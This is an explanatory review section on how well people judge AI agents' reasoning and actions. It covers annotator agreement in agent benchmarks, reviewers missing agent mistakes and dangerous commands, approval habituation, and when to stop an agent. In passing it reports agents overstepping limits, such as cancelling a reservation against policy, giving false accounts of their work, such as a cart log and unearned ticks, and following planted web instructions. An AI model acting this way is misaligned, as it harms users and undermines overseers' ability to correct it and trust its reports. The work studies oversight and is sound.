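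Du and colleagues' method is closer to forecasting, because it measures how much each step changes the chance of reaching a particular answer. They asked language models to identify the steps that changed this chance by more than ten percentage points, which made up about 2% of all steps in the main test. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the estimates allowed. Models trained for the task scored roughly half of that maximum on wrong solutions, but only 10–20% of it on correct ones. Nobody has given people the same task, but they might find it equally hard, since the two checks in the geometry solution look much alike.

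### Newer experiments with partial text

The two main human studies each used a few dozen items and open models from 2025. Both also tested narrow tasks, refusals in one and grade-school mathematics in the other. It is hard to know how the results would differ for current models. GPT-5.6-Terra's diagnoses were much more predictable from its records than those of older models, so better forecasts may be possible. But people would still have to find the relevant signs, possibly in much longer reasoning.

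In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in models' reasoning found it long and repetitive, and they lost track of the argument when a model corrected itself or changed direction. They also read in different ways. Some examined the initial plan, others focused on key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. People who read so differently could easily make different forecasts from the same prefix.

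Other recent studies are related to this question but don't answer it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) had 100 people rate how predictable and comprehensible different kinds of reasoning were. Unedited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 out of 5 for comprehensibility, while reasoning that a program had generated to be verifiably correct scored 4.56. But the participants could see the model's answer, so they gave their impressions without having to predict anything. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people make predictions before and after they read a model's explanation of its own behaviour, but such an explanation isn't an unfinished output.

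In the tests that do use partial reasoning, the readers are language models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures whether a weaker model can successfully continue a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), models read part of the reasoning about a word problem and predict the final answer. In one example, a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning, and the reasoning stops at "36 / 2 =", the calculation for the afternoon. The model is expected to predict 54, the total for the day.

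People could take this test almost unchanged, but they would need to see the original problem, which the models in that example did not see. Without it, a reader who correctly works out that the baker makes 18 muffins in the afternoon could still get the answer wrong because they didn't guess that the question asks for the total. Researchers would also need to estimate p for each prefix.

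## How consistently do people judge an agent's individual actions?

People agree fairly well on whether an agent's action was useful when they have the complete record, detailed rules and reference material. They agree less on whether the agent was allowed to act, and much less on which action caused a failure. Few studies ask people to judge an action before they see what happened next.

### What makes actions harder to judge

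A reader can usually check a line of algebra against the lines above it. To judge an action, they also need to know the situation when the agent acted. If an agent booking a room clicks "Reserve", the click is right only if the page showed the correct room and dates, and the log may not record what the page showed. A mistaken click may also be impossible to undo.

An agent's exploration can look like a mistake, and it can also do harm. A model that tries a value of x while solving an equation and then abandons it has only written extra text, but an agent exploring an unfamiliar website may accidentally submit a form. An exploratory click that is sensible on a search page can be reckless on a payment page.

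The judge may also not see what the agent saw. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts studied failures of multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles share a task. When an agent failed to find something online, the experts had to visit the websites themselves to work out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an automatic check on customer-service agents. The check received shortened messages, and in the cases Im traced, the cuts had removed facts such as an order's status and the check rejected valid requests.

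### Useful, neutral and harmful steps

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, which ranged from answering questions with a search tool to serving simulated customers. Two annotators independently labelled each step +1, 0 or −1. For example, a reasonable attempt to open a page that turns out to be unavailable gets a 0, while misreading a page gets a −1. All annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test.

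The two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the level of chance agreement that these figures imply:

chance agreement = (0.891 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.53

The high agreement may not extend to exploratory steps. Only about 5% of steps ended up with a neutral label (3–10%, depending on the type of task and whether the agent succeeded). If each annotator had marked 5% of steps as neutral, but never the same ones, they would have disagreed on 10% of all steps. They actually disagreed on 10.9%, which is compatible with almost no agreement about which steps were neutral. They probably agreed more than that, but the overall disagreement rate doesn't show how much more.

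The error-propagation rule, under which an error carries forward to the steps that depend on it, also makes the 89.1% less precise than the number of steps suggests. Suppose the booking agent types the wrong date at step 4 of 15, never corrects it, and every later step depends on that date. Two annotators who notice the mistake will give the same label to all 12 steps from step 4 onwards. If only one notices, they may disagree on all 12. The rule spares annotators from deciding whether a well-executed search for the wrong date deserves credit, but it also means that the 8,509 labels represent far fewer separate decisions.

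Fan and colleagues tested whether the rule makes labels more useful, using AI models as judges. Each judge's labels helped to select one of eight attempts at a research task. Without the rule, the share of correct selections fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% for another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for a third. These percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the test probably used 53 tasks, and the changes would amount to seven, three and two tasks. This is modest evidence for the rule, and it doesn't show that people apply it well.

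### How much the annotators' aids contributed

Annotators in the pilot studies for AgentProcessBench were less consistent, especially on web research and customer service. Fan and colleagues responded by giving annotators official solutions and labels from three AI models, in addition to the complete trajectory, and told them to check every step themselves. But two annotators who copy the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong.

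One of Fan and colleagues' two replies to this worry is that the final human labels matched each of the three models' labels only 66.9–72.1% of the time, so annotators can't simply have copied any one model. But they may still have followed the models to some extent, mainly on the steps they found difficult.

The second reply is stronger. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the AI suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps, so most of the original labels don't depend on the suggestions. Still, the disagreement rate was 15.9%, compared with 10.9% in the main study. If chance agreement was still about 53%, kappa would have been roughly 0.66. Fan and colleagues think the suggestions mainly made the work easier, but agreement could also have dropped because annotators were no longer copying the same suggestions. Researchers could separate these explanations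 by checking whether the original labels match the AI suggestions more often than the new group's labels do.

Im's annotators had less help with similar customer-service tasks. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 complete conversations. They had the company's policy and a record of each change to the database, but no correct answers or AI verdicts. They answered three questions about each conversation:

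| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? (first attempt) | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? (after a meeting to clarify the rule) | 74.2% | 0.31 |

The second question matters most for actions that are hard to undo. In one conversation, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. A judge who doesn't check the cancellation against the policy could easily miss the violation.

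The meeting about the policy question led to a rule that an agent complied if the final state of the database did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. Both annotators then answered "yes" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63%. Raw agreement rose by nine percentage points, but kappa didn't improve. The rule also shifted the judgment from the agent's individual actions towards the result.

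These kappas aren't directly comparable with the 0.767 in AgentProcessBench, because Im's annotators judged whole conversations. Im also chose the sample partly by how automatic evaluators had disagreed, which may have made the cases harder to judge than usual. Still, the results suggest that people can disagree about whether an action was permitted even when they have the policy and the full record.

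### Faults that are easy to point to

The kind of fault also affects agreement. In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two annotators looked for 11 kinds of defect in 200 coding cases. They judged whether a trajectory contained a defect, rather than labelling each action. They agreed on 83% of these decisions, with an overall kappa of 0.65.

| Defect | Meaning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Step | The agent repeats a tool call although nothing has changed | 0.77 |
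| Long Chain | The work keeps growing without consolidating progress | 0.75 |
| Dead Step | Nothing later makes use of an action's result | 0.72 |
| Context Coupling | Parts of the system share so much context that their boundaries blur | 0.55 |
| Wrapper Workflow | A workflow only passes work along and adds nothing | 0.52 |
| Weak Tool | The agent has a suitable tool but rarely finds or uses it | 0.47 |

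The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 50% for every defect, so the rarity of some defects doesn't by itself explain the low kappas. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to how locally observable each defect is. This fits Duplicate Step, where an annotator can point to two identical calls, but it fits Long Chain less well, because that defect concerns the whole run. A better explanation may be that annotators can see repetition and delay in the log but have to imagine a better-designed system to decide that a workflow adds nothing.

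*LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, found a similar pattern. Two researchers labelled failures of control in 185 trajectories. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 on whether a trajectory contained any such failure, 0.79 for loops and 0.47 for the category "other".

Annotators can agree closely on a defect that someone watching the agent couldn't spot at the time. A watcher can notice a duplicate step as it happens, but can't be sure a step is dead while the agent might still use its result. The kappa of 0.72 for dead steps therefore depends on annotators having the rest of the trajectory.

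### Finding the action that caused a failure

For their dataset, Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked the three experts to find the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the agents continue correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. In the paper's notation, Z is 1 for a failed trajectory and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the original trajectory and τ′ is the trajectory after agent i's action at step t has been corrected, the error is decisive when:

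Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The experts did not rerun the agents with corrected actions, so they had to imagine τ′.

The experts' written guideline also differed from the formula. The guideline was to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps. Suppose a planning agent makes a decisive error at step 3 and a browsing agent makes a more serious one at step 8. The formula selects step 3, but the guideline selects step 8. Two careful experts could therefore disagree if one followed the formula and the other followed the guideline.

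Each expert first labelled a third of the runs alone and marked the cases they were unsure of, which made up 15–30% of their labels. The group then discussed those cases until everyone agreed, and the experts checked one another's other labels. The work took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared the experts' initial votes only on the uncertain cases, so the study has no agreement figure for the whole dataset.

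*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often annotators agreed on longer trajectories, which averaged 156 steps. The 22 annotators, all graduate students in computer science, knew that each run had failed and could read its complete history. They looked for the earliest decisive error that remained uncorrected at the end. In 310 comparisons between two annotators, both named the same agent role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time.

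The 40.3% agreement is close to the 43.4% for the first wrong step in Yeadon and colleagues' physics pilot, and it is far above chance for trajectories this long. But accepting neighbouring steps raised agreement in the physics pilot to 64.3%, whereas accepting any step within five raised it only to 50.3% here. In 38.1% of comparisons here, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart. Most of these disagreements therefore can't be about where one step ends and the next begins, and the annotators probably blamed different events.

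An example from the benchmark shows why this is difficult. A travel-planning agent recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget but not the room price. An annotator could blame the agent that recorded the price, the one that used it to plan the budget, or the one that failed to catch the mistake. Under the rules, annotators must select the step that introduced the error, but they first have to trace the wrong price back to that step.

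Two annotators agreed much more closely in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,184 failed coding runs, than annotators did in *LongRCA Bench*, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. Both started from the same AI-written draft, then reviewed the complete trajectory and finalised every label. In *LongRCA Bench*, the AI model supplied only factual summaries and did not suggest where the error was. A shared draft can raise agreement, but the two studies also differ in their tasks, labels and measures, so the draft may not be the main reason for the gap.

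### Judging an action before the next one

Kahlon, Rom and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, came closer to the conditions of live review. Two professional annotators imagined operating a phone for someone who couldn't. They went through recordings of phone tasks and marked where an agent should consult the user. For example, if a user wants a train from London to Brighton, the agent has to ask which London station to leave from. On 200 recordings that both labelled, kappa was 0.64.

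Annotators marked only about 6% of steps in the full dataset. If both annotators marked 6% of steps in the shared recordings, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that they gave the same label to about 96% of steps, but that only about two-thirds of each annotator's marks matched the other's. When both marked a step, their questions for the user always had the same meaning. They also tended to agree on how necessary each question was, with a correlation of 0.78.

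Annotators probably agreed more often because they had to mark the step at which the agent needed the answer for its next action. For example, an agent ordering shoes should ask about the brand when it has to choose one, not at the start. Without this rule, two people could agree that the agent should ask but mark different steps.

The annotators may have seen later steps. Kahlon and colleagues told them to rely on the user's request, the screenshots and the session history, but do not describe hiding the later screens. The recordings already existed, and the researchers waited until an annotator had marked a step before cutting the recording off there. An annotator who looked ahead could have seen the person in the recording choose a station, which would make the need for a question more obvious.

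In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators could not look ahead because they judged each step before the model generated the next. The model proposed a plan and then one step at a time, each with a thought, a choice of tool and an input for it. The annotator approved or rewrote each part, and the model continued from the approved version. This produced 1,731 step labels for 485 tasks.

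This design shows annotators only the steps taken so far, but it doesn't measure how consistent they are. Nath and colleagues controlled quality through repeated review instead of comparing independent labels. In the final review, they and three trusted annotators checked every example and corrected mistakes. They then rechecked the examples where four AI models' final answers all differed from the reference answer. These reviewers could see how each task had ended, so even ToolComp's labels are not purely judgments of unfinished work. Rewriting rejected steps also removes evidence about whether the first annotator was right, because nobody sees what the model would have done next.

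In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 2,264 actions by agents that operate computers. Agreement was much higher than in the phone-automation study, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. An action counted as misaligned if it followed someone else's instructions, caused unauthorised or unwanted effects, or could not reasonably help with the user's task. Inefficient and exploratory actions counted as aligned, so annotators did not have to distinguish exploration from error, a distinction that makes other labels difficult.

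The material was also easier to judge than ordinary agent behaviour. An experienced annotator had filtered out uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. More than half of the misaligned actions followed malicious instructions planted in web pages or pop-ups, and the researchers had inserted other deviations on purpose. Ning and colleagues define the task as judging an action before it runs, and they give automatic detectors only the history, the current screen and the proposed action, but the human annotators may have seen more.

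### Step judgments, forecasts and interventions

Nearly all of these studies describe their labels as judgments of steps or errors, but some of the labels aren't strictly judgments of a step. Whether an error "remains uncorrected at the end" depends on the whole trajectory. A person watching the travel planner could know at once that the room's price was wrong, but to apply this label during the task, they would have to predict whether a later check would correct the mistake.

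None of the studies asked people for such a forecast. Researchers who want to test one will need a reliable record of how each task ended, and human labels may not provide it. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of finished phone tasks and agreed only 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. A correct forecast could therefore be marked wrong because someone mislabelled the outcome.

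The phone-automation study covered only one kind of intervention judgment, when to ask the user a question. In a sample of 100 marked steps, 89 called for more information from the user and only seven for confirmation before an action that might cause harm. The recordings also showed people carrying out the tasks, not agents making mistakes. The kappa of 0.64 is therefore evidence about when to ask for a missing detail, and may not apply to decisions to stop an agent before a harmful action.

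## Do reviewers catch an agent's mistakes in time?

Reviewers miss many mistakes they had a chance to correct. In one experiment, people missed almost half of an agent's wrong answers, although they had about five minutes to check each answer. In another, participants approved most of the dangerous commands mixed in with routine ones. Few researchers have observed people reviewing an agent while it works, so some of the best evidence comes from reviews of finished work.

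### How people oversee agents in practice

A user booking the trip to Lisbon could approve the agent's plan before the agent starts, approve single actions such as payments, watch the browser as the agent works, or interrupt it. To approve a plan, they have to predict how it will turn out. To approve a payment, they have to judge one proposed action while the agent waits. If they are only watching, they get no prompt and have to notice trouble while the agent keeps working.

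Developers rarely watch a coding agent while it runs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, worked out plans with the agent, and reviewed its code afterwards. But most never made a point of reading its reasoning during the run, and the others only skimmed it.

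Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers assigned small, quick tasks. The interviews took place in summer 2025, and this explanation fits less well now that users leave agents running for hours.

Developers who noticed trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long conversation. Interrupting the agent didn't always help. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't work once it had gone off track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

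The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more output than anyone can read. But a reviewer who checks only the plan will miss any mistake the agent makes in carrying it out. The booking agent could have a correct plan and still type 12 June instead of 21 June.

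### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This difference doesn't prove that users review plans more carefully, because a plan prompts them to reconsider what they want, while most single actions are routine. If only 3% of those actions deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

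Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who approve everything quickly get through more requests. But even the early rate was low, although the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

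Anthropic ran the experiment to support an automatic check that it was about to make the default. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in this experiment, so readers can't tell how many needless interruptions would come with the check's higher detection rate.

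A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that users gradually let the agent do more without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often but didn't intervene much more. The trend may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have just taken time to change it.

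*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend when people reviewed work after the agent had finished it. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general.

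Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to approving, because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to keep inspecting the code just as closely. But better code could also explain both trends, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

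### Supervising three tasks at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action and a live view of the browser, and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, the only live one, twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

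| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

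The agent's mistakes in the aquarium task were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

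These results measure the person and the agent together, so they don't show what share of the agent's mistakes people caught. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and did not compare the pairs with people or agents working alone. The study does show that noticing a mistake in time may not be enough, because the reviewer must also be able to correct it.

### A clearer display of finished work

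Many participants found the agent's record long and repetitive. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct.

Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did worst partly because it emphasises the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process had looked reasonable.

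For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They saw four tasks with the original display and four with the new one. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

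| | Original display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The new display saved time but doesn't seem to have helped people find more errors. The reported averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Total correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 only because participants rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

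The increase in confidence may have come from the green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting. A tick appeared even when the agent's report was false. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

Participants in the third study could also search the web and redo the task themselves, and many did. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer than 13 out of 24 errors.

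### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers look for a mistake when nothing signals one. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the supplied tests missed, and one with a failure that the tests caught. Participants reviewed the code after the agent had finished it, but they could still correct it before handing it over.

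Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and some then suspected a trap. The first-round rate is therefore probably closer to how often people fix silent defects when they have no reason to be suspicious, although it also depends heavily on the tasks. Across both rounds, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

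More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no such difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for detecting missed defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they left a defect unfixed. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

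Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that could not expose the defect. One task required a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down in all 71 cases:

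| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the defect. A company that only records whether reviewers ran a test or opened a file would therefore overestimate how much they catch.

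A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect could be much smaller. If the effect is real, people reviewing an agent that usually succeeds will often be less careful when it fails.

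### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use deceptive designs, known as dark patterns, to push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people complete eight tasks on such sites themselves and oversee OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Participants watched recordings of the agent and could pause them, or skip them to signal disagreement. This is similar to watching the agent live, except that participants could not correct it and see what it did next.

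Tang and colleagues write that overseeing the agent reduced the chance of falling for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation both with and without the agent, and in the remaining two, the results were worse with the agent.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent rather than the oversight. Operator avoided the manipulation on its own in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks are better evidence about the reviewers, because the agent left the decision to them.

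| What the website did | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Selected an unwanted option in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Used confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| Pressed the user to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20% | 33% |
| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping counted as avoiding the manipulation even if the participant hadn't recognised it, and the study did not account for the downsides of needless stops.

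Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had chosen. One later returned to the site and realised that the agent had probably picked a smaller pack of bin bags than they would have wanted. Reviewers who look only where the agent looks may not notice that it should have chosen something else, even if they can check whether it clicked correctly.

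### How much time reviewers have

Reviewers may have plenty of time to catch some mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between a mistake and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

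The AI model that found the mistakes and the evidence could see the whole run, so both may have been much less obvious at the time. A long gap also doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

### When to stop an agent

A reviewer who suspects a mistake has to weigh the harm of letting it through against the cost of stopping for nothing. Let p be the probability of a mistake, L the loss that stopping would avoid if there is one, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when:

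p × L > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C / (C + L). If there is a one-in-ten chance that booking the non-refundable €180 room is a mistake, the expected saving from stopping is 0.1 × €180 = €18. There is a nine-in-ten chance that the stop is needless, so stopping makes sense as long as a needless stop costs less than €18 / 0.9 = €20.

L is often smaller than the full cost of the mistake. If the agent has a 90% chance of catching a wrong date on the summary page, stopping it earlier avoids an average loss of only €18, and the acceptable cost of a needless stop falls to €2. L also falls if the reviewer can't fix the problem, as with the aquarium prices.

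The formula compares stopping now with letting the agent continue unchecked. But a reviewer can often wait for more evidence, as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. For example, the reviewer can let the agent fill in the hotel form and check it just before payment, when all the details are on one page.

The reviewer also needs a reasonable estimate of p. People are poor at predicting a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident in code whose defects they had missed. A low threshold for actions where a mistake would do serious damage offers some protection, because the reviewer then stops to check even when a mistake seems unlikely.

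### Reviewing every action or only irreversible ones

This example uses hypothetical figures. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2% are harmful. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 stops, or 11%, are justified. The stops are still worthwhile if the average mistake they catch would have done more than about eight times as much harm as a needless stop (98 / 12 ≈ 8). But a reviewer who finds that about nine in ten alarms are false may start to ignore them.

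The assumed catch rate is close to the rate of 13 in 24 in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, where people had minutes for each answer. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch about three harmful actions and miss 17. The assumed false-alarm rate is probably too high for permission requests, since Claude Code users reject only 3% of them for any reason.

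Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible and that half of the harmful actions are among them. If the reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Review everything | Review only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Irreversible mistakes caught | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reversible mistakes caught | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
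| False alarms | 98 | 9 |

Reviewing the other 900 actions catches six more mistakes and adds 89 false alarms. If each review takes ten seconds and each false alarm takes two minutes, the extra work takes about 328 minutes, or 55 minutes for each mistake caught. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if a reversible mistake takes longer than that to undo. By the same calculation, reviewing the irreversible actions takes about six minutes for each mistake caught.

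Reviewing every request could also make people less careful. If reading 1,000 requests instead of 100 cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%, the reviewer would catch three irreversible mistakes instead of six. The decline among Anthropic's testers makes this plausible, but no study here has compared the two policies directly.

Reviewing only irreversible actions requires identifying them first, which is hard because the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the situation. For example, a command that resets a programmer's files to their last saved version does no damage if nothing has changed since, but otherwise it can erase a day's work.

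An irreversible action can look correct on its own but depend on an earlier mistake. If a booking agent asks only "Pay €180?", the user may approve without noticing that the agent chose the wrong date. The request should therefore include the choices the payment depends on, such as the dates and the cancellation terms.

Some harmful results involve no irreversible action. The agent in the aquarium task could estimate a price and report the wrong saving without needing approval, so users would still have to check the final answer before relying on it.

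### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, override it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but an ordinary travel-booking agent would usually not count as high-risk.

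These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval, have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight requirements, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

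Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A provider could measure the share they do catch by inserting known errors into ordinary work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many the overseers stop in time. It would also need to count how often they stop the system when it hasn't made a mistake.

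## What do unreliable step judgments do to process supervision?

Occasional random mistakes in step labels do limited damage, because a model trained on many labels can average them out. Mistakes that many labellers share are more harmful, since the model learns them. If people disagree about which steps are wrong, developers also can't easily tell which of two models reasons better.

### From labels to scores

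A process reward model is usually a language model that developers have trained further on labelled steps. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability r that the latest step is correct. Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. A common measure of the gap is:

Loss = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

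If the model gives a correct step a 90% chance of being correct, the loss is about 0.11 when the labeller marks the step correct and about 2.30 when the labeller wrongly marks it incorrect. The wrong label therefore changes the model more than the right one would have. Wrong labels have the most influence when the model was confident and right.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps were correct, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 60%, and twenty such steps give 36%, so this method slightly favours short solutions. Scoring each solution by its weakest step would avoid that, but it made little difference in their tests. They got a right answer for 78.2% of problems when they chose solutions by the product, and for 77.6% when they chose by the weakest step.

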